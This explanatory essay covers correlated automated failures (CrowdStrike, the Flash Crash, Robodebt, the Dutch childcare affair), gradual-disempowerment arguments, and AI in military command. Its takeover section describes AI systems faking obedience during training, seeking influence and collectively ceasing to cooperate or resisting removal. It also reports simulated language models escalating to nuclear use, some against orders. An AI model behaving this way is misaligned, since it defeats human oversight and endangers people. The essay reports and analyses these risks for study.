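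The guarantee holds only if the rankings are more likely to put the better of two candidates first than second. A ranking biased against some group can violate this condition. If the correct order of two candidates can be half as likely as the wrong one, the guarantee weakens from a half to a fifth, and for arbitrarily bad rankings the loss can grow with the number of firms. The proof also assumes that no candidate has negative value. The 2021 paper allowed for employees who cost more than they produce, and found cases where the best possible total is positive but the shared algorithm leads to an overall loss.

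The model applies to decision-makers who compete for the same people or things, such as firms hiring staff, universities admitting students and banks seeking good borrowers. It does not apply to benefit offices, because when one office pays a claimant, it takes nothing away from another office. The model also does not cover the more familiar worry that one algorithm will shut the same applicant out everywhere. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply to that worry that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm.

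### The CrowdStrike outage and the Flash Crash

None of this depends on advanced AI, and four well-documented failures involved little or none. The simplest began on 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the software that protects its customers' computers. According to the company's root cause analysis, a new detection rule tried to read a twenty-first item of data when the software supplied only twenty. Windows computers that received the update crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted.

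CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included some at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time, and CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get almost all of them running again.

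CrowdStrike was a single point of failure for customers that had little else in common, many of which had bought its software to make themselves safer. The failure also removed fallbacks, because passengers whose airline had stopped flying could not always switch to another.

The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 was a cascade. The two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on it that September. At 2:32 p.m., when traders were already nervous, a large investor began to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier one of that size, managed partly by hand, had taken more than five hours.

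The program sold faster when trading was heavy, as if that meant there were plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were passing the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume and sped up the program's selling. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and kept only about 200. As prices fell, other firms' software stopped trading, almost no buyers remained for some shares, and a few trades went through at a penny a share.

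The futures exchange's systems automatically halted trading for five seconds, a pause known as a circuit breaker, and prices began to recover. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by about three o'clock, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. The cause is still in dispute. American prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with helping to cause the crash by spoofing, which means placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing. On either account, each program did roughly what its owner had designed it to do, and the damage came from how the programs reacted to one another.

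### Robodebt

Those two failures were obvious within minutes. Australia's Robodebt scheme kept issuing wrong debt notices for years, because a wrong notice looks just like a correct one.

The scheme searched for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits. The tax office had records of annual pay, but Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the software divided a person's annual pay evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

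Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her pay for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight she was out of work, and she would owe money unless she could prove otherwise.

The national welfare agency had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the person's agreement. According to *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview, officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under the new scheme, the agency passed that work to the people it suspected, some of whom had to find payslips from five years earlier. The agency left its compliance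 team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

In September 2016 the scheme went from a trial on about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files officers had previously reviewed in a year. In earlier pilots only about 40% of people had made contact, so averaging would decide a large share of the cases by default. By late January 2017 the scheme had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had processed.

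In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them.

Robodebt was mainly a correlated failure, because hundreds of thousands of decisions were unsafe for the same reason and none had caused another. It was also partly a cascade, because debt collectors then pursued the debts and the government took money from people's tax refunds. Benefit payments continued, so only the part of the welfare system that recovered overpayments broke down. The government had to abandon the method and cancel the debts.

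The scheme took a long time to correct despite early warnings. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, and by the end of 2016 newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts. The agency paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. That April the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015.

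The Ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and the information commissioner were among several bodies that might have stopped the scheme. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, quotes the royal commissioner, who was dismayed that none of them hindered it. The government stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, after its chief legal adviser found that aspects of the method broke the law.

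Compensation is taking even longer. The settlement of a first class action paid out about A$112 million in 2022. The royal commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, and the claimants went back to court. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) puts the cost of the new agreement at up to A$548.5 million, on top of the refunded debts. The government had expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion. The court approved the agreement in June 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that payments to people who asked for an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, about thirteen years after the first pilots.

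People made the worst decisions in this history. Officials chose the averaging rule, kept the legal advice from Cabinet and defended the scheme when it failed, and the software worked as they had specified. Advocates of delegation can fairly say that better software would not have treated a yearly average as a fortnightly wage. But the software applied one bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people before anyone with the power to stop it did, and it replaced the officers who would have phoned an employer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that agencies make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts. An expert could have found the error in this scheme from the line that divided a year's pay by 26.

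### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, officials and judges took part in many more of the individual decisions, and the errors were still correlated. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For years, if it suspected fraud or found that a parent had failed to document even a small part of the cost, it could demand the whole year's allowance back. Many families received bills for tens of thousands of euros. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the authority had treated parents as a group instead of looking at each case. If investigators suspected a childminding agency, they suspected its customers too.

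From 2013 the authority also used a statistical model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model was simple, but it learned from past cases, which makes it the only one of these four systems that resembles modern AI. One of its inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, a use of data that the Dutch data protection authority ruled unlawful and discriminatory in 2020. The same kinds of family were therefore repeatedly selected for inspection, and once an inspector found a missing document, the all-or-nothing rule applied.

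The affair harmed tens of thousands of parents. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group of them, but the country's highest administrative court kept upholding the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and compensating the families has taken years longer.

This was a correlated failure too, and the model explains only part of it. An official handled each file and parents could appeal to a judge, but the officials and judges all applied the same reading of the same law, so more human involvement would have done little to make their decisions independent. This weakens the contrast between independent officials and a shared machine, because decisions by people who follow one rule can also have a correlation close to 1. A government therefore cannot judge its exposure to correlated failure by counting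 its software suppliers, since its offices may also share a rule or a set of records.

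## The case that humans gradually lose control of their institutions

Robodebt and the Dutch childcare affair both ended because people could still force their governments to stop. Claimants sued, journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions, and ministers eventually had to answer for the results. Those who warn of gradual disempowerment expect the public to lose this power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known statement of the argument that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. A peer-reviewed version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, followed in July 2025. Critics have disputed almost every step of the argument.

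### Why institutions have served people so far

The argument starts from the observation that economies and governments give people much of what they want, though nothing guarantees this. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and also without trying, because the systems cannot run without them. A shop sells coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because its customers have wages to spend. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century.

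Governments depend on people too. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave states a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. This dependence gives people unintended influence over the state, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. With or without AI, an individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but societies hardly ever unite in that way. Cowen expects AI systems with many owners to keep one another in check, and sees no real argument that American and Chinese systems would collude against people.

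Kulveit and colleagues claim less than Cowen suggests. They accept that states have seized property and committed genocide, and say only that those states still needed people, which limited how long they could fail their populations. Their argument also doesn't require collusion, because firms that separately replace their staff to save money will weaken workers as a group. Cowen's point about ownership is harder to answer, because owners might keep the influence that workers lose.

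### What changes when AI does the work

Steam engines, tractors and computers all replaced workers without ending popular control, and in many countries the vote spread while factories were automating. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks, so people could move to work that machines could not do. A calculator can do a sum, for example, but a person has to know which sum to do. If AI can do both, people may have no other work to move to.

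If they are right, earlier automation turned out well because employers and states still needed people after each wave, so its good record cannot settle the argument. Rising wages would not settle it either, because in a simple model in their paper, wages grow while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it takes over the last ones. The argument depends on AI doing nearly all work better or more cheaply than people, and no economy is near that point yet.

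People might let AI replace them in institutions because each replacement benefits the organisation that makes it. A firm whose managers must approve every investment may lose to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Training a human expert takes years, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow labour laws for staff, but not for software. Also, if students expect AI to draft contracts, fewer will train as lawyers, and firms will then have to use the AI.

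*Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, describes how this might look to the people involved. The first bank with AI traders and the first politician with AI advisers do better than before, so their rivals copy them. By the time a company's board overrules its AI, taking back control has become expensive, and the share price falls.

### How a state could stop needing its citizens

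Most governments rely heavily on taxes from people who work. If AI systems produced most of the output, the profits from AI would supply most of the revenue, and a government would have less financial reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or another resource instead of from its citizens' work. The rulers of a rentier state can ignore most people as long as they share the money with the army and other powerful groups.

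*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state spends oil money on services and jobs for citizens who have little say in government. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence. Absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, requires something more, such as AI businesses outbidding households for land and energy.

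Norway is harder for the theory to explain, because it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so Norway does not show what happens when a state does not need its citizens to do these things.

Elections could continue but matter less. Ministers might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing law means, and voters might need AI to understand the laws that resulted. Parliament would keep the right to decide, which Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but real authority, or effective control over decisions, would move to the systems that supplied the information. A government that did not need its voters' work would also lose less by ignoring them.

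Obedient AI administrators would not question an instruction, apply a rule leniently or resign, as civil servants can. They would also not take bribes or build up private power, so both leaders and citizens would have reasons to prefer them. The danger is that they would carry out bad or illegal instructions. Robodebt shows that human officials are an unreliable safeguard, though the government's chief legal adviser did eventually help to end the scheme.

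War could speed up the replacement of officials with AI. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that a long conflict could wear down a fragile state until it used AI in place of the officials and commanders it lacked. They consider this plausible but dependent on circumstances, and say AI could have the opposite effect if it assisted the remaining staff.

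Armies and police forces limit governments in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. They can overthrow a government, or stand aside while others do, so rulers have to avoid angering them and the communities they come from. Soldiers can also refuse particular orders. In August 1991, members of elite Soviet units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons would weaken both limits unless their designers found some substitute for a soldier's refusal. AI surveillance could also let a government break up a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

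### Whether owners and leaders would keep control

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that most people could lose influence this way but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of the machines, who are people and could tell AI systems to invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it and give the proceeds to people.

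Davidson also finds it hard to see how the American president, the Chinese leader or the heads of AI companies would lose power to AI systems that obeyed them and told them the truth. The systems would warn them, and a group that small could probably reach a deal. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power to obedient AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that does not do what people want.

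In a comment on Davidson's essay, Kulveit argued that holding a position does not guarantee power. English kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what happens to them. Kulveit expects AI systems, likewise, to serve institutions rather than the people who nominally lead them. If the US government's systems served the state, officials would end up approving whatever the systems proposed, whereas if they served the president personally, the country would become a dictatorship.

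Another reader objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, and Parliament later replaced James II. If the comparison holds, people in power would probably notice they were losing control and fight to keep it.

Part of this dispute is about how much human control puts a firm at a disadvantage. Suppose that the owners of one firm tell their AI to make as much money as it can, and the owners of a rival give the same instruction but add that they must stay in charge. If human control slows the rival down, the first firm wins, and its owners no longer run it. But the rival's AI might be able to run the business just as fast while its owners decide only how to spend the profits, in which case keeping control puts them at almost no disadvantage. The disadvantage might also last only while firms make their AI trustworthy, or it might recur as the systems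 change. A recurring disadvantage does much more to favour firms that give up control than a temporary one.

Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of the argument. In it, about twenty leading AI companies sell systems that flatter their users and do a little useful work, but spend more than 99% of their effort on things no person values. Leaders prefer AI that justifies their choices to AI that warns them, and hundreds of officials and executives cannot agree to stop. Davidson found this scenario coherent and more persuasive than expected, but still thinks such large changes are unlikely.

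The objection is strongest against the claim that all humans would lose control. It is less reassuring about institutions, because a government that does not need its citizens could serve a few dozen people and ignore everyone else. Those people, or the AI systems carrying out their orders, would be a single point of failure for the whole state.

### Whether institutions could correct the drift

Societies often use one institution to restrain another. If companies become too powerful, voters can elect a government that regulates them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the institution being restrained can also influence the one restraining it. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from AI could do the same. Culture might also become a weaker restraint. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them,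 but AI systems could keep spreading it.

If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, households would be safe from poverty but could still lose power, because they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the state would have to do what the labour market used to do. They show that weakness in one institution can spread to others, but not that it would spread faster than voters and courts could repair it.

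AI might also help repair institutions. Davidson suggests that everyone could have an AI system that represents their political interests, and that truthful AI advisers could help leaders reach agreements. Because the decline would be gradual, people could study it as it happened and respond with better tools than they have today.

Kulveit and colleagues agree with some of this. They also propose faster democratic processes, compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. To detect the problem early, they would track AI's share of GDP and the fraction of companies' major decisions that AI makes. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly temporary. The more money a limit costs, the greater the incentive to get around it, and a country that adopts one alone may fall behind its rivals. They say nobody has a concrete,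 plausible plan for stopping the process.

Employment figures may not reveal that humans are losing control of their institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, points out that workers will probably compete with people who use AI before they compete with AI alone. It adds that people working with AI could win because they are more efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well. Institutions could then drift away from those values while people still held most of the posts.

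In a sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that these scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In reality, people who lose work or influence organise against the change, and others organise to defend it. The process could therefore stall, reverse or take different courses in different countries. This is only partly reassuring, because Jedlička thinks serious social conflict could begin before the most advanced AI arrives.

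Resistance also takes skill, and officials may lose theirs if AI does their work for long enough. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates this loss in a government. After 15 to 20 years, the simulated government's human capacity had fallen too low to recover. Safeguards such as a right to contest decisions delayed that point to 25 to 35 years. The simulation illustrates how a handover could become hard to reverse, but its timings are not a forecast for any real government.

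*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. A country that could still retrain officials and switch off its AI systems would not be permanently disempowered by this standard, however much it relied on them.

Estimates of the likelihood are personal judgements. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, gave a 40% chance that humanity would gradually hand over control during the 2030s in a way that leads to extinction by 2050. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are.

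### How slow delegation could end in sudden collapse

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline, and a way it could end abruptly, in *What failure looks like* (2019), six years before Kulveit and colleagues. He began with the fact that machine learning works best on goals people can measure quickly. Reported crime, for example, is easier to measure than actual crime. If a police force tells an AI system to reduce reported crime, the system may start by helping to prevent burglaries. Later, the easiest way to lower the number may be to discourage victims from reporting them, as human managers also do.

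At first, officials would notice such tricks and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, officials would need AI to find the tricks and design the new measures, and that AI would also be working towards a measurable goal. People would become richer for a while, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, but thinks most would aim at the wrong targets. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

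In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano added that AI may even take over the work of understanding a field well enough to apply AI to it. Few people might then be able to tell whether a hospital or a ministry was doing its job. The argument up to this point doesn't require any AI system to have an aim beyond the target its owners gave it.

In the second part of *What failure looks like*, this dependence grows until society could not recover if many automated systems failed at once. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster pushes a few systems into conditions unlike those in their training, and they make mistakes. For example, software at a damaged port might send fuel to the wrong places. Power companies' systems would then have to handle unfamiliar shortages. Their mistakes would disrupt hospitals and banks, and frightened people would make mistakes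 too.

How far such a cascade spreads depends on how much work institutions gradually delegated to AI in earlier years. The shock may cause only a week of disruption if the port, the power company and the hospital still have staff who can work without the software, but if those people left years ago, nobody can take over. Such a collapse could happen without any AI system having aims of its own, just as simple trading programs caused a cascade in the Flash Crash.

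AI systems might deliberately stop cooperating if they have aims of their own. Christiano worries that training will sometimes produce systems that seek influence. Such a system has a good reason to perform well in training, because developers deploy the systems that do well. It would look like a system that was simply doing its job, and tests for good behaviour might only teach it to look good.

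Christiano does not know how often this would happen. One reason to expect it is that influence would be useful for many different goals. But developers train systems through many small changes, so they might get a system that roughly does what they want before any system is clever enough to fake obedience.

While people can still shut these systems down, the systems can best gain influence by cooperating. Once society can no longer recover from their failure, that incentive disappears for all of them at about the same time. Many could then stop cooperating together without having agreed to, a correlated failure caused by the change in incentives. Generals might give an order and find that nothing happened, then try to respond through other systems that also ignored them. People can start to rebuild after an ordinary accident, but these systems would still be running and might resist removal.

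Small failures, such as an automated company taking its customers' money and disappearing, might give some warning. But if engineers fixed each one quickly, there might never be a medium-sized failure that persuaded governments to spend heavily on prevention. Reversing course could also become impossible. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. AI systems would then be doing almost everything, and they would not want people to undo the change.

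Davidson doubts that AI would stay slightly unreliable long enough for humans to lose control gradually. Millions of capable AI systems could spend years trying to make AI more trustworthy. If they were reliable enough to make progress, each generation could make the next more trustworthy. If they were too unreliable to make progress, some might be sabotaging the work, and people would face an ordinary AI takeover instead of a gradual decline. Davidson concedes that the research might get harder as AI systems become more intelligent and their work more complex.

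Christiano finds it hard to see how people could withstand a cascade on this scale without a large and expensive effort to depend less on machines. That effort would include keeping staff who can run essential services by hand. These staff would be useful whether the systems failed by accident or stopped obeying on purpose, so a government could start paying for them before anyone knew which danger was more likely.

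## The case that AI in military command makes accidental war more likely

In Christiano's scenario, war is one of the shocks that could make automated systems fail. Other researchers worry that AI in military command could start a war that neither side wanted. They fear that a conflict could escalate (become more violent or dangerous) too fast for leaders to stop, or because of bad advice.

People who make this case worry mostly about what happens before anyone decides to fire. Every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). But AI already helps to produce the assessments and plans that reach those people. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes an AI system at Nellis Air Force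 Base in Nevada in 2025 that had the job of building courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff puts to its commander. The Pentagon's strategy for linking its sensors, commanders and weapons also includes the communications for nuclear forces, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out. AI mistakes can reach commanders in the same way. The US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in spring 2026 after a chatbot misidentified its cargo, according to *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (Ruberry, 2026).

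### Why speed could push leaders to strike first

When one side's armed forces buy faster sensors and planning tools, the other side has less time to respond. If an army can find an airfield, choose a weapon and approve a strike in ten minutes, its rival has less than ten minutes to decide whether to move its aircraft. A staff that cannot work that fast may hand more of the work to software. Tong Zhao, a Princeton University researcher quoted in Common Dreams' *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time*, expects that very short timelines will give military planners stronger reasons to rely on AI.

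Speed can also make it more costly to be attacked first. Suppose a leader expects a war to cost the country 50 if it strikes first and 200 if the rival does, while peace costs nothing. If the leader waits and the chance of an attack is p, waiting has an expected cost of 200p. Striking first makes war certain and costs 50. Waiting is therefore better unless p is above 50/200, or 25%. A leader who reasons this way strikes first only if

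chance of attack > cost of war after striking first ÷ cost of war after being struck first

With slower targeting, a surprise attack might destroy only a few aircraft, and the loss from being struck first might be 60 instead of 200. The leader would then wait unless the chance of an attack was above 83%. Fast, accurate strikes lower this threshold for both sides. Each leader also knows that the other is making the same calculation, and so has more reason to expect an attack. The economist Thomas Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in 1960.

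A country whose missile submarines would survive any attack can retaliate later, so it gains little by firing first. The argument that AI makes accidental war more likely is therefore weaker for an all-out nuclear strike than for attacks on airfields, radars and satellites, which are easier to destroy. A war that began with attacks on those targets could still become nuclear.

Two automated systems could also react to each other before any leader has decided to attack. American and Chinese experts raised this danger in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, according to BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation*. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity. The other country might mistake that response for a deliberate attack and retaliate before officials on either side understood what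 had happened.

### A border incident, minute by minute

Suppose that two nuclear-armed neighbours, East and West, both use such systems.

- **02:00.** A West surveillance drone loses its satellite signal in a storm and drifts four kilometres into East.
- **02:01.** East's air-defence software labels the drone a scout for an air raid, because West has used drones that way in exercises. The software switches on every radar along the border. Nobody has to approve this, since a radar harms no one.
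- **02:02.** West's warning software detects forty radars starting at once, a pattern that its records link to missile launches. It recommends sending aircraft to other airfields, and the duty officer agrees, because parked aircraft are easy to destroy.
- **02:04.** East's software detects the aircraft taking off and raises its estimate of the chance of an attack from 5% to 30%.
- **02:05.** West's cyber-defence software finds an intruder in a military network and automatically disables the foreign server that the intruder is using. The same server carries some of East's early-warning data, so part of the border disappears from East's screens.
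- **02:07.** East's planning software offers three options. The fastest is a missile strike on West's airfields, which will be pointless after 02:15, when the last aircraft will have left.
- **02:09.** East's president joins the call. The briefing covers the aircraft, the missing data and the deadline. It describes the drone as a scout, as the software did eight minutes earlier.

The president has six minutes, and the software's 30% estimate is above the 25% threshold in the earlier example. Yet every action so far has been defensive, and most of what each system reported was true. East's software wrongly treated West's reactions as new evidence. West moved its aircraft because East had switched on its radars, so the take-offs revealed almost nothing about West's plans.

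People make this mistake too, but usually more slowly. An officer in East might have telephoned West about the drone and got an answer in twenty minutes, before either side had done much else. Trading programs reacted to one another in a similar way during the Flash Crash, but the exchanges could cancel trades afterwards.

The example depends on some convenient assumptions. The chain of events would probably have stopped if a person had needed to approve any action against a foreign network, or if the president had distrusted the 30% figure. The main danger comes from combining automatic actions with a deadline that leaves no time to question them.

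### Whether AI could calm a crisis

AI could also reduce the risk of accidental war. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that better information reduces uncertainty, and that rivals who understand each other's forces are easier to deter. It adds that software trained on past events should treat war as unlikely, because wars are rare and extra surveillance flights are common. In the border incident, such a system might have kept its estimate near 5%. But designers may make a warning system sensitive, because a missed attack could be far worse than a false alarm.

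An AI adviser might also slow a decision down. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American foreign policy institute, suggests that an AI adviser could challenge a leader's assumptions or argue against the preferred plan. In East, it might have pointed out that East's own radars could explain the aircraft. The institute also warns that a country that decides more slowly could lose the initiative.

In early 2023, CSIS ran an experiment with 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They led a fictional country, Green State, in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State, over a small ally. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups and told only one group how much AI Purple used. The groups otherwise received the same information, and Purple's moves followed a script that escalated from threats to missile strikes on Green's warning radars.

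In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. CSIS found no significant difference between the groups' choices. Players in both groups mixed diplomacy with other kinds of pressure, though the group that knew less about Purple's AI made more diplomatic contact. CSIS concluded that AI is not inherently escalatory.

The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion. With only 29 players, it was likely to detect only a large difference. CSIS also varied what players knew about a rival's AI, so the result cannot show what happens when software advises the players themselves or acts automatically. Some players did worry that Purple's warning systems might mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations to attack.

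### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

If leaders take advice from AI, it matters whether that advice is too aggressive. Researchers have studied this mostly with language models in simulated conflicts. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), put five models in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, often building up arms against one another and, in rare cases, using nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, but Fujimoto and Benz (2025) report similar behaviour in twelve newer ones. In their study, better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and some models launched nuclear strikes against orders.

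The most widely reported study is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

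On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it intended to do and an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time, so neither could see the other's before choosing its own.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 rungs, which Payne adapted from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. The lowest eight were concessions, with complete surrender at the bottom. Above them were a return to pre-crisis positions, eleven kinds of diplomatic, economic and conventional military pressure, and ten nuclear steps. The nuclear steps ran from announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored a first limited nuclear strike at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000, but gave the models only verbal descriptions of the actions.

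No model ever made a concession. The mildest action that any of them chose was the return to pre-crisis positions, in 6.9% of choices. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made a rival back down: the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. The three models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games reaching 450 or more | Games reaching 850 or more | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
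| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the scenario. It reached 450 in only one of its six games without a deadline, and lost all four of those against other models. In games with a deadline, it reached 450 every time and won six of eight. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline might have considered it safe. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the time limit may not be the whole cause. Two of the four scenarios with deadlines also threatened the player's country or government with destruction.

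### What the 95% figure means

Accounts of the study often cite a figure of 95%, but they disagree about what it measures. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, apply it both to games in which at least one side made nuclear signals and to games with tactical nuclear use, while Common Dreams says that the models decided to deploy nuclear weapons in 95% of scenarios. According to Payne's paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both sides did so in 95% of games. There was also what Payne calls tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The headlines are based on this last figure. Because it is a share of games, a single strike in a 40-turn game was enough for that game to count.

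Even this figure may be slightly too high. Payne counts every action that scores 450 or more as tactical use, but the rungs at 850 and 950 are threats and preparations. A game could therefore count even if one side only threatened to destroy cities and nobody fired. In one game, Claude chose the 850 rung and wrote that it would stay below actual nuclear use.

The accidents in the simulation are more relevant to accidental war. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made it one to three rungs more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Payne prompted the models to consider telling their rivals about the accidents, but none did, and the rivals took them for deliberate aggression.

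All-out nuclear war occurred three times in Payne's games. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one case and a series of limited strikes in another, and accidents escalated both to all-out war. Most of the escalation in the games was deliberate, so they are weak evidence that AI would start a war by accident. But they suggest that an accident is more dangerous when a model has already escalated close to all-out war.

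### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

A larger test produced less alarming results. Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and the AI data company Scale AI built a benchmark from 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. In 76 of them, the model chooses how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. It has five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The other scenarios cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

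The researchers varied which real countries appeared in the scenarios and added sentences to some of them to increase the pressure, producing 9,514 versions. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options in a new random order each time, giving about 380,000 answers.

Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers about escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together made up 8% of answers from ERNIE and 23% from GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers, more than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. A model's average caution is therefore a poor predictor of how often it recommends nuclear use.

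The results look very different from Payne's, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. One reason is that a game gives its players many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, which makes roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one nuclear strike would be

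1 − 0.98³¹ = 47%

So a small risk per decision can become a large one over a long crisis. But 47% is only half of Payne's figure, even though 2% is higher than any model's rate in the benchmark. Something else about the games, such as their rules or the rival's aggression, must have raised Payne's figure.

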